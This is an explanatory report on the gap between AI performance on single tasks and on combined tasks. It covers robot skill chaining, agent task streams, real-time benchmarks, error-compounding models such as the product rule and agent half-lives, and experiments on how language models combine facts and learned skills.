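# Single Tasks and Combined Tasks: How AI Performance Differs, and Whether the Gap Is Closing

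## What the gap is and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often do worse on jobs that need several of their abilities together than on tests of one ability at a time. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated household robot's skills separately, starting each skill from a good position. The robot opened a door in all 7 attempts, picked up an object in 28 of 29 and turned on a switch in 7 of 8. When it had to make microwave popcorn from start to finish, it completed fewer than half of the eight steps on average.

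In one short task from BEHAVIOR-1K, a large collection of simulated household activities, the robot has to fetch a bag from the countertop, put it in the microwave and cook it. The official description, BEHAVIOR's *Task 40*, lists an average duration of 1 minute 48 seconds. Failures often occur between steps. For example, a robot can open a door correctly but lose sight of the object it needs to pick up next as it does so.

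Four terms from this experiment recur across the field. The robot's movements came from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. An agent worked above these models. An agent is an AI model that acts in steps through tools and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and control loop. Teleoperation is the remote control of a robot by a person, and it provides much of the training data. In *ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, people steered two kinds of robot through 100 demonstrations of each of 30 basic tasks.

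Single-task performance is how often a system succeeds when it is given one task, or one part of a task, alone and from a good starting state. An integrated task requires several abilities, jobs or streams of information to work together, each affecting the others.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

One way to measure the gap is to compare performance on each part of a task with performance on the whole sequence, as the popcorn experiment does. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) ran a more controlled version in simulation. They tested a vision-language-action model called π0.5, without further training, on 64 ordered pairs of tabletop skills. The robot reliably pushed a plate to the front of a stove when that was its only task. When it had to open a drawer first, it then followed its usual path to the plate and hit the open drawer in all ten trials.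 The second skill was no harder, but the robot did not adjust to the change it had made in the scene. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports a similar loss on CALVIN, another robot benchmark, where a subtask tested alone starts from a position like those in the training data but the same subtask in a sequence may not.

Another approach compares how an agent does on a task alone with how it does on the same task among others. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten or twenty computer tasks, such as building a program or processing data, which arrived over time on one shared machine. No task depended on the result of another, so one wrong result could not make other tasks fail. The agent had to decide when to start each task, which tasks to run at the same time, and how to stay within the memory limit. An agent that was good at every task could still run out of time before starting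 several of them.

The last comparison is between environments that stay the same while the model thinks and those that keep changing. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls the first kind "synchronous" and the second "real-time". Most coding work is synchronous because a file does not change while the model considers it, whereas an auction is real-time. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 50 web and game tasks both ways, pausing the clock while the model was thinking in one condition and letting it run in the other. The model needs the same skills in both conditions, but thinking uses up time in the real-time one.

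Two models can rank differently when a game is paused and when it is running. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, a strong reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model built for quick decisions that took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six game types. With the games running, it averaged 1.51 on a 100-point progress scale, while Jev averaged 13.51. Both scores are low, but someone choosing between the models for live play based on the paused scores would have picked the worse one.

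A robot that cooks dinner while someone gives it further instructions faces all of these difficulties at once. A single score for the robot could not separate their effects, which is a reason to run experiments that change one thing at a time.

The gap is separate from versatility, which is one model's ability to do many tasks one at a time. The historical example is DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). Gato was a single network trained on 604 tasks, and it reached more than half of the expert score on over 450 of them. It could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a real robot arm. But each task ran as a separate episode, so Gato never had to do two tasks at once or use one to complete another.

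A single model that handles many tasks can perform worse than a set of models that each specialise in a few. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one model shared across 100 household tasks succeeded in 27.2% of attempts. A set of models, each trained on a subset of the tasks and assigned to its tasks in advance, succeeded in 40.6%. Specialisation explains only part of this 13-point gap, because some of the gain came from picking better saved versions of the models and better settings. The gap also does not measure how much performance a robot loses when it has to combine skills, since both setups attempted complete household tasks.

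### Two measures: the gap and retention

The gap is the success rate on single tasks minus the success rate on the matching combined task, in percentage points. Retention is the combined-task success rate divided by the single-task rate. For example, if a system succeeds 90% of the time on tasks alone and 60% of the time when they are combined, the gap is 30 points. Retention is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%, so the system still does two of every three tasks it could do alone.

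The same arithmetic works on the experiments above, with the paused world standing in for the single task in the last row.

| Comparison | System | Simpler setting | Integrated setting | Gap (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill alone, or straight after another (Zhang and colleagues) | π0.5 | 98.0% | 14.2% | 84 | 14% |
| Ten jobs run separately, or in a shared stream (Zhu and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 in the Claude Code harness | 74.9% | 53.9% | 21 | 72% |
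| The same | Kimi-K3 in the Kimi Code harness | 74.3% | 68.1% | 6 | 92% |
| Paused world, or moving world (Tang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 14% | 56 | 20% |

These rows can't be meaningfully ranked against one another because they differ in tasks, systems and the kind of difficulty added. The two middle rows, however, are comparable. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, two Chinese language models, scored almost the same on separate jobs but 14 points apart when the jobs were combined. This is the best argument for measuring the gap, because no single-task leaderboard would have predicted that difference.

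A gap is also a difference between two measured rates, so errors in either rate affect it. The 95% interval for Kimi-K3 runs from a loss of 17.7 points to a gain of 5.6 points, so its performance may not have dropped at all. A task with several steps will show some gap even if combining the steps makes none of them harder, because each step is another chance to fail.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, scored 79.5% on separate jobs and 54.4% in a stream of ten. On a heavier set, with twenty jobs in the stream, it scored 58.1% on separate jobs and 35.4% in the stream. The gap fell from 25 points to 23, which suggests that the agent coped slightly better with the heavier load, but retention fell from 68% to 61%, which suggests that it coped worse. The gap is the number of successes lost per hundred attempts,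 while retention is the share of the separate-job success rate that remains in the stream. Readers need both original scores to interpret either measure.

### What "closing" can mean

Whether the gap is closing depends on how it is measured. Suppose an early version of a system scores 60% on single tasks and 30% on combined tasks, and its successor scores 90% and 60%. The gap is 30 percentage points for both versions, but retention, the combined score as a share of the single-task score, rises from 50% to 67%. The successor also completes twice as many combined tasks.

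The gap is also hard to interpret when single-task scores are near the maximum. A system that scores 90% on a task alone can gain at most 10 more points on it, and once it nears 100%, almost every further gain on the integrated task narrows the gap. Part of that gain may still come from improvement in the individual skills. For example, a robot that already scores 98% on a test of grasping objects from easy angles might learn to grasp them from awkward ones. This wouldn't raise its test score, but it would help a great deal in the middle of a long task. The gap would narrow, and an observer might conclude that the robot had become better at combining skills when it had really become better at grasping.

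A small gap can mean that a system is weak, because a low score on single tasks leaves less room to fall. Wu and colleagues scored five robot models on basic skills and on new tasks that combined them, with partial credit for progress. On a single-arm robot, π0.5 scored 83.3% on the basic skills and 30.4% on the combinations, a gap of 53 points. SmolVLA, the weakest of the five, scored 33.3% and 6.6%, a gap of only 27 points, and did not fully complete any combined task.

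Even when the gap really narrows, there are several possible causes. Performance on the parts may have improved, the loss from combining them may have fallen, or the system may have received more time, better tools or human help. Zhang and colleagues show how large that last effect can be. When they added a routine that returned the arm to its starting pose between skills, success on the second skill rose from 14.2% to 82.8%, and the gap fell from 84 points to 15 with no change in the model. This is as useful as any other improvement to a person who wants the plate moved, but it is no evidence that the model has learned to combine skills. We can attribute the improvement to the routine only because the experimenters held everything else fixed.

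### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison can isolate the performance loss from integrating tasks if it uses the same system, tasks, scoring, time, and tools on both sides. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

The system being measured includes both the model and its harness. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out that one model produces different results in different harnesses, depending on how each harness prompts the model and what information the harness assembles. A model may do well with only a code repository and a problem description, but choose tools badly when its harness offers dozens. Zhu and colleagues treat each model-harness pair as one system and measure how much worse it performs in the stream than in its own separate runs.

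Tests of single and combined tasks need to use the same instances of each task, not just tasks with the same label. In *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a version of π0.5 opened doors in 78% of attempts when the task was cooking hot dogs and in 9% when it was making popcorn. If that robot failed to make popcorn, its trouble opening the door would be enough to explain the failure, without assuming that it also had trouble combining skills.

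Differences in scoring can distort the gap just as much. Full-task success counts only attempts that meet every goal condition. The Q-score, common in household robot tests, gives 1 for full success and otherwise the fraction of goal conditions met. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the shared model with 27.2% full success had a Q-score of 0.46. Wu and colleagues gave π0.5 a basic-skill score of 83.3%, which includes partial credit, but its rate of full success on the combined tasks was 15.8%. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 67.5 points, while the gap is 52.9 points when both are scored the same way.

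The popcorn contrast also falls short here, because the two sides were scored differently. Rui and colleagues had an AI model judge the single skills, with people reviewing its decisions, while one person watched videos of the long runs and counted the steps completed. I think most readers would agree that the contrast is large enough to hold despite this difference, but it does not give an exact size for the gap.

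Time and tools are the hardest to equalise. In AOS-Bench, each separate job had four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory to itself, while the jobs in a stream had to share the same amount. Zhu and colleagues say the separate runs are a reference for ability, not a comparison at equal resources, so the measured losses include any caused by sharing. Human help also has to be accounted for, because an attempt in which a person takes over by teleoperation for the difficult step no longer measures what the robot can do unaided.

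A test in a moving world is a test of timing, so the experimenter must decide what counts as time. Claude Opus 5's 14% in the table was measured in real time, which depends partly on the speed of the servers running the model. Tang and colleagues also tried a clock that advanced one simulated second per 64 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, for every model. On that clock Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and the gap was 40 points instead of 56. Real time is the better guide for someone about to deploy the model, while the token clock is a better measure of how well the model budgets its thinking.

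Comparing scores from two different benchmarks usually violates several of these conditions at once. Ma and colleagues note that recent robot models typically exceed 80% on benchmarks of short tasks, while the best result they cite for BEHAVIOR-1K was 31.4%. The tasks, models and measures all differ, so the difference of roughly 50 points does not isolate the effect of combining tasks. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable either. *vla-eval* (2026), which drew on 1,704 papers to build a leaderboard, found that the SimplerEnv benchmark covers three robot configurations with incomparable results, and that some papers on the LIBERO benchmark report four groups of tasks and others five.

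To measure how much of the difficulty of long household tasks comes from combining the steps, researchers must test a model on the individual steps of those same tasks. Ma and colleagues did this for all 50 of the tasks they studied. Even when starting from correct states, their better model completed only 48.4% of the steps.

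## Calculations of how errors add up in a combined task

Forecasting success on a whole task from a success rate for single steps, such as the 48.4% that Ma and colleagues measured, requires an assumption about how failures on different steps are related. The simplest assumption is that they are independent. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is then p × p, and the chance of completing all n is pⁿ, a calculation known as the product rule.

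Over 20 steps, a success rate of 95% per step gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for the whole task. A rate of 99% per step gives 82%. Raising the success rate per step by 4 points therefore raises the success rate for the whole task by 46 points.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which the whole drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
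| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

In a 20-step task, the product rule alone produces a gap between the success rate on each step and on the whole task of 59 points if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and 17 points if each succeeds 99% of the time. A system that improved from 95% to 99% per step would therefore close most of its gap without getting any better at combining steps.

### How well the product rule holds

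*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the product rule to argue that benchmarks of short tasks understate progress. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and must finish the whole task with probability s, the longest task it can complete has about ln s ÷ ln p steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would therefore lengthen the task that the model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693, though progress would appear to be ending if judged by the benchmark score alone. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

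The same researchers then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they inserted more, so past errors made new ones more likely. Larger models had the same weakness. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

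Agents can also do better than the product rule predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested them on chains of requests to software services, using the same segments alone and in sequence. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments alone, which predicts a 35% pass rate for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the difference comes from lenient grading, since the benchmark counted only a chain's final result and the earlier checks that later work depended on. The other likely reason is that failures were concentrated in the same chains, because a model that could handle the early segments in one simulated environment could usually handle the later ones too.

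In an arithmetic experiment in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Qwen3-8B was less likely to get the same steps right when they were part of a longer task. Each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) describes a related loss when several unrelated tasks share one prompt. The model shortens its reasoning on each task by about the same proportion, and performance drops most on the tasks that need long reasoning.

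Some published figures cannot test the product rule, though they appear to. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each segment of a long computer task with a probability of 0.88, against 0.74 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Over six segments, the probabilities were 47% and 16%. This shows how a modest difference grows, but the researchers calculated each segment rate as a geometric mean from those same long runs, so raising it to the sixth power has to give roughly the total.

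Treating all steps as equally risky is another simplification. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied the product rule to every token a model writes and concluded that long outputs were bound to go wrong. At a 1% error rate per token, only 37% of 100-token answers would be correct. The paper argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, drop the fixed error rate. They propose that small disturbances inside the model build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. Their formula, which has two adjustable numbers, matched the accuracy of three models on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some deviations.

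### A test for excess failure

Since real failures can be correlated in either direction, a result below the product rule does not prove that combining the parts made them worse. Firmer limits exist, which mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds. The whole cannot succeed more often than its least reliable part, so the upper limit is the lowest p. The worst case is that the failures never coincide and each one spoils a different run. The failure rates then simply add up, and subtracting their sum from 1 gives the lower limit:

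max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ success on the whole ≤ lowest p

Suppose a combined task has three parts that each succeed 90% of the time alone, and all three must succeed. The combined task succeeds 90% of the time if the parts always fail on the same runs, 73% if their failures are independent, and 70% if their failures never overlap. No pattern of correlation can push the rate below 70%, so an observed rate of 60% proves that the parts do worse in combination than alone. At least 10 points of the shortfall are excess failure, meaning failure that the parts' separate success rates cannot account for.

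The tabletop robot that Zhang and colleagues tested clearly fails this test. If two skills each work 98% of the time alone, both should work in at least 96% of runs. In the experiment, the second skill worked only 14.2% of the time when it followed another, so both skills worked in at most 14.2% of runs.

The test is less useful for long tasks unless each step is very reliable. With 20 steps at 95%, the failure rates add up to 100% and the lower limit is zero, so even a combined success rate of zero would be consistent with the separate rates. At 99% per step, the lower limit is 80% and the test is useful again. The test also needs enough runs. A system that succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts has an observed rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the true rate could still be above 70%. With 120 successes in 200 attempts, the interval is about 53% to 67% and the conclusion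 is much safer, provided that the 90% rates are well measured. Even then, the result doesn't show the cause. One skill may disrupt another, the later parts may start from worse positions, or the parts may have to share time that each had to itself when tested separately.

### Half-lives and the rate of failure

Real work rarely divides into a known number of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The agent's half-life, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length t is 2 to the power −t/h.

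For an agent with a half-life of 4 hours, an 8-hour task is two 4-hour tasks in a row, so the success rate is 50% × 50%, or 25%. The longest task it can do with probability p is h × ln p ÷ ln 0.5, where h is the half-life. For 80% success this is 0.322 × 4 hours, or about 1.3 hours. For 99% it is 0.0145 × 240 minutes, or about 3.5 minutes.

Ord took the data from METR, a research organisation that reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. He found that his curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted the results about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. At a constant failure rate, it would have an 80% success rate on tasks of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

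A constant failure rate fits less well across models. It implies that the task length for 80% success is about three times shorter than the length for 50%, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which the failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

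The change matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. Both columns below describe an agent that succeeds half the time at 4 hours.

| Required success | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, Weibull shape of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds |

The 12-second estimate is not very reliable. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord points out that the 99% mark is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Ord calls such estimates "deeply uncertain".

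A falling failure rate also doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour on half of all tasks, and a 90% chance on the other half. After one hour 70% of the runs survive, and after two hours 53%. The failure rate drops from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, although it is constant on every task, because many of the runs on hard tasks have already failed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proved that METR's kind of curve is compatible even with failure rates that rise within every task.

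Running each task several times can help separate these explanations, but only if the opening of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own, which was not true in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. If that condition holds for METR's tasks, its repeated runs give no evidence of a falling failure rate and, for several leading models, some evidence of a rising one. The half-life is still useful for tasks with success rates near 50%, but it is a poor guide to how long an agent can work with a 99% success rate.

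### Catching and fixing errors

All these formulas assume that mistakes are never corrected. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a check then fixes 80% of the errors, the success rate per step rises to 99%, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. But if the check also spoiled 1% of the correct steps, the success rate would be about 98% per step and only 67% over 20 steps.

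Agents seldom make this check themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely noticed their own mistakes and often failed to recover after the first one. In one group of tasks in *The Cost of Failure* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 40.2% of runs that contained a visible error, such as a rejected action, and in 62.5% of runs without one. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, since they cause both errors and failures.

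A system can catch errors by repeating each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a language model answered each small step several times until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and, as the worst case, all wrong votes agree. A lead of three votes leaves roughly one wrong step in a million, so a million-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. A lead of four raises that to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes very long tasks feasible. But the errors must be independent, because if the model makes the same mistake every time, the wrong answer wins the vote.

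On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). If each line had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and nothing had caught the errors, the chance of a correct proof would have been about 1 in 24 million.

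Lean changes how errors add up because it rejects a faulty step, so a mistake leads to another attempt instead of ruining the whole proof. Finished pieces also don't have to be redone. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that once mathematicians have added a lemma, a smaller result used in larger proofs, to Lean's library, later researchers can use it indefinitely. Lean cannot choose a promising approach, though, and Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work. A household robot has no comparable check, at each step, that the bag is still where the robot left it.

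### Consistency on easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often models fail at things most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four similar variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter score requires four correct answers to each of the four variants, 16 in all, and on that score the five averaged 86%. (The researchers ran every question six times and calculated the chance that four of those runs, drawn at random, would all be right.)

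If errors were independent, a model at 97% would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual rate was 86%, so errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, which voting would not fix.

Putting these numbers into the product rule as the reliability of one step of an agent's work would produce meaningless forecasts. Over 20 steps, 97% would give 54% and 86% would give 5%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one model in a trial group had failed, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on a typical easy request. The models also answered in a single turn, without tools, whereas an agent sees the result of an action and may be able to repair it. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, an error that hardly matters to an agent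 that edits text files. The 86% also already combines 16 answers, none of which builds on another.

Human volunteers with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, so the models' 97% does not show that they perform worse than people. However, nobody tested the volunteers for consistency across repeated tries and variants.

### The O-ring model of jobs

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) applies the product rule to jobs. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer modeled a good that takes n tasks to make, each done by one worker. A worker's quality, q, is the share of its full value that the good keeps, on average, after that worker's task. The value of the output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

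Under this rule, the benefit of improving one task depends on all the others. In a job with ten tasks, raising one from 90% to 99% adds 8 percentage points to the job's success rate if the other nine are at 99%, but only 1 point if they are at 80%. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why workers' pay can differ by more than their skill.

The same calculation shows how one weak task affects an AI system's overall performance. If an agent has a 99% success rate on each of nine tasks and 50% on the tenth, its success rate on the combined task is 46%. Making the nine perfect would raise that only to 50%. If a person took over the tenth task and succeeded 99% of the time, the combined rate would reach 90%, so a little human help can make a deployed system look far more capable than it is alone.

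Kremer assumed that several mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. This assumption often fails for AI, because a model can make many inexpensive attempts and keep one that passes a check, as Claude could with Lean. The multiplication also treats the whole as worth little when one part goes badly, although a report with one wrong figure may still be useful. It also leaves out the time and money spent on retries.

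A more basic difficulty is that someone has to list the steps before multiplying their success rates, and they can easily leave out problems that occur between steps, such as a robot losing sight of the popcorn bag as it opens the microwave.

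## Experiments on combining skills and instructions in language models

The simplest combined task for a language model is a two-step question. To give the birth year of the singer of "Heartbreak Hotel", a model must identify the singer as Elvis Presley and recall that he was born in 1935. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 models often answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. They named this failure the compositionality gap. The gap did not shrink as the models grew, because larger models improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

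### Two-step questions with and without written reasoning

The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly on their own. Suppose a model answers both parts correctly for 80 of 100 questions, and answers the combined question correctly for 48 of those 80. It fails on the other 32, so its compositionality gap is 32 ÷ 80, or 40%. This equals one minus retention, calculated on those 80 questions alone. Missing knowledge can't explain these failures unless the model guessed one of the parts correctly.

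*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the measurement on newer models with four kinds of question, including arithmetic and translation. This time the gap shrank with size, from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but all of that improvement came by 70 billion. Written reasoning also helped, since a model that has already written "the singer is Elvis Presley" has only a one-step question left. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasoned first, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answered at once. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for V3.

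A correct answer to a two-step task doesn't prove that a model took both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal states of a small Llama model. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite appeared partway through. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, so the model may have linked the film directly to the year.

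*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that make such shortcuts unlikely and required them to answer immediately. For example, one question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age when he died (86, so the answer is radon). GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60%. On three-step questions they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four-step questions every model scored at or near chance.

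The gains come partly from extra computation. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from runs that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gives the model more processing before it answers but no new information. Without this padding, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. Better recall may also have contributed, since Opus 4 reached 52% on a set of better-known facts. In January 2023, Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. He proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

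Combining newly learned facts is harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o fictional facts, so that the models could not have memorised the combined answers. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two new facts, but they could sometimes combine a new fact with one they already knew.

Small models struggle even when the prompt contains all the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a birth year. Guessing would score 33%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Earlier research cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a partial explanation: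 a model may retrieve the linking fact correctly, but its later layers often don't use it.

### Learned skills that fail in combination

Factual questions leave some doubt about what a model had already learned. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reduced that doubt by teaching models new skills one at a time. The researchers kept each model's parameters fixed and trained a block of 20 extra input vectors for each skill. Placing the block in the prompt makes the model apply the skill to the text that follows.

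The researchers taught four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters six skills for editing strings of digits. One skill moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. To test the two skills in one call, the researchers put both skills' blocks before 26647378 and accepted only 66747328. To test them over two calls, they ran the first skill and gave its output to the second. They also taught three models six skills for editing a customer record, such as doubling the total.

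| Skills | Model | Both skills in one call | One skill per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Record editing | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Record editing | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Record editing | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% includes one training run in which a digit skill had failed to learn. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%.

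Weak individual skills cannot explain these results. The record-editing scores include only pairs whose skills each worked at least 90% of the time alone, so by the limits on combined success, both should work in at least 80% of runs. The best average was 7.6%, which leaves at least 72 points of excess failure. Difficulty with edited records cannot explain the gap either, because in the two-call runs the second skill received the first one's output and nearly always succeeded.

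Combined skills failed partly because of their position in the prompt. When the researchers left 20 empty positions between a digit skill and its input, 63 of 66 trained skills mostly stopped working, even with no other skill present. They then retrained the skills with random or neutral material in the gap. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, every retrained skill scored 100% alone, but the median pair still succeeded only 0.3% of the time. For 25 of the 27 pairs on that model, the first skill usually still worked with a random block of the same length and scale as the second skill's block, but not with the second skill's block itself. Only 9 pairs on Gemma and 12 on the 7-billion-parameter model showed this pattern, so the cause may differ between models.

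In a swap test, researchers retrained each digit skill next to fixed blocks for other skills, and median success on those pairs rose to 98.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 95.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then replaced each fixed block with a separately trained block for the same operation. Every replacement worked at least 90% of the time alone, but success on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, respectively. The retrained skills had apparently adapted more to the particular blocks than to the operations they performed.

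The models did combine skills successfully in one condition. Before learning the six new skills, they had practised basic operations such as reversing a string, and each new skill was trained alongside most of those operations. When the researchers paired a new skill with one of the operations it had been trained alongside, median accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models. This rules out a general inability to do two operations in one call, but it doesn't show whether the pairings worked because the basic operations were familiar or because they were built into the model.

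The experiment was limited to small models and artificial tasks, and the researchers supplied the skills in the right order, so the models never had to plan. Two calls also took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as one and made the intermediate result explicit, so the comparison isn't at equal computation. Most deployed systems use written instructions instead of trained vectors. When the researchers wrote the record-editing skills out as documents, the 7-billion model came within 10 points of its two-call score on 17 of 29 pairs. It did well mainly when the two skills edited different fields. The documents still interfered on all six pairs in which order matters. For example, adding 5 to a total of 40 and then doubling it gives 90, but doubling first gives 85.

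### Failures between steps of a reasoning problem

An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, looked for similar failures in ordinary reasoning benchmarks. They had a stronger model break each problem into steps, then gave the tested model the answers to the first step, the first two steps and so on, until it solved the rest. In one problem, the model must work out how much Janet earns a day when her ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and then another 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each. If a model fails, still fails when told that she uses 7 eggs, but succeeds when told that 9 are left, An and colleagues would conclude that it can multiply, but cannot subtract and then multiply.

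An and colleagues tested six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that models with similar overall scores had different weaknesses. Llama-3.2-3B and Granite-3.3-2B solved 19% and 18% of a set of problems about dates and times. Llama more often needed help with single skills, such as reading dates, while Granite more often needed help where several skills met. On scheduling problems, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when given the answers about overlapping times, and 44% when also given the answers about free slots. The researchers attribute many such failures to interactions between skills.

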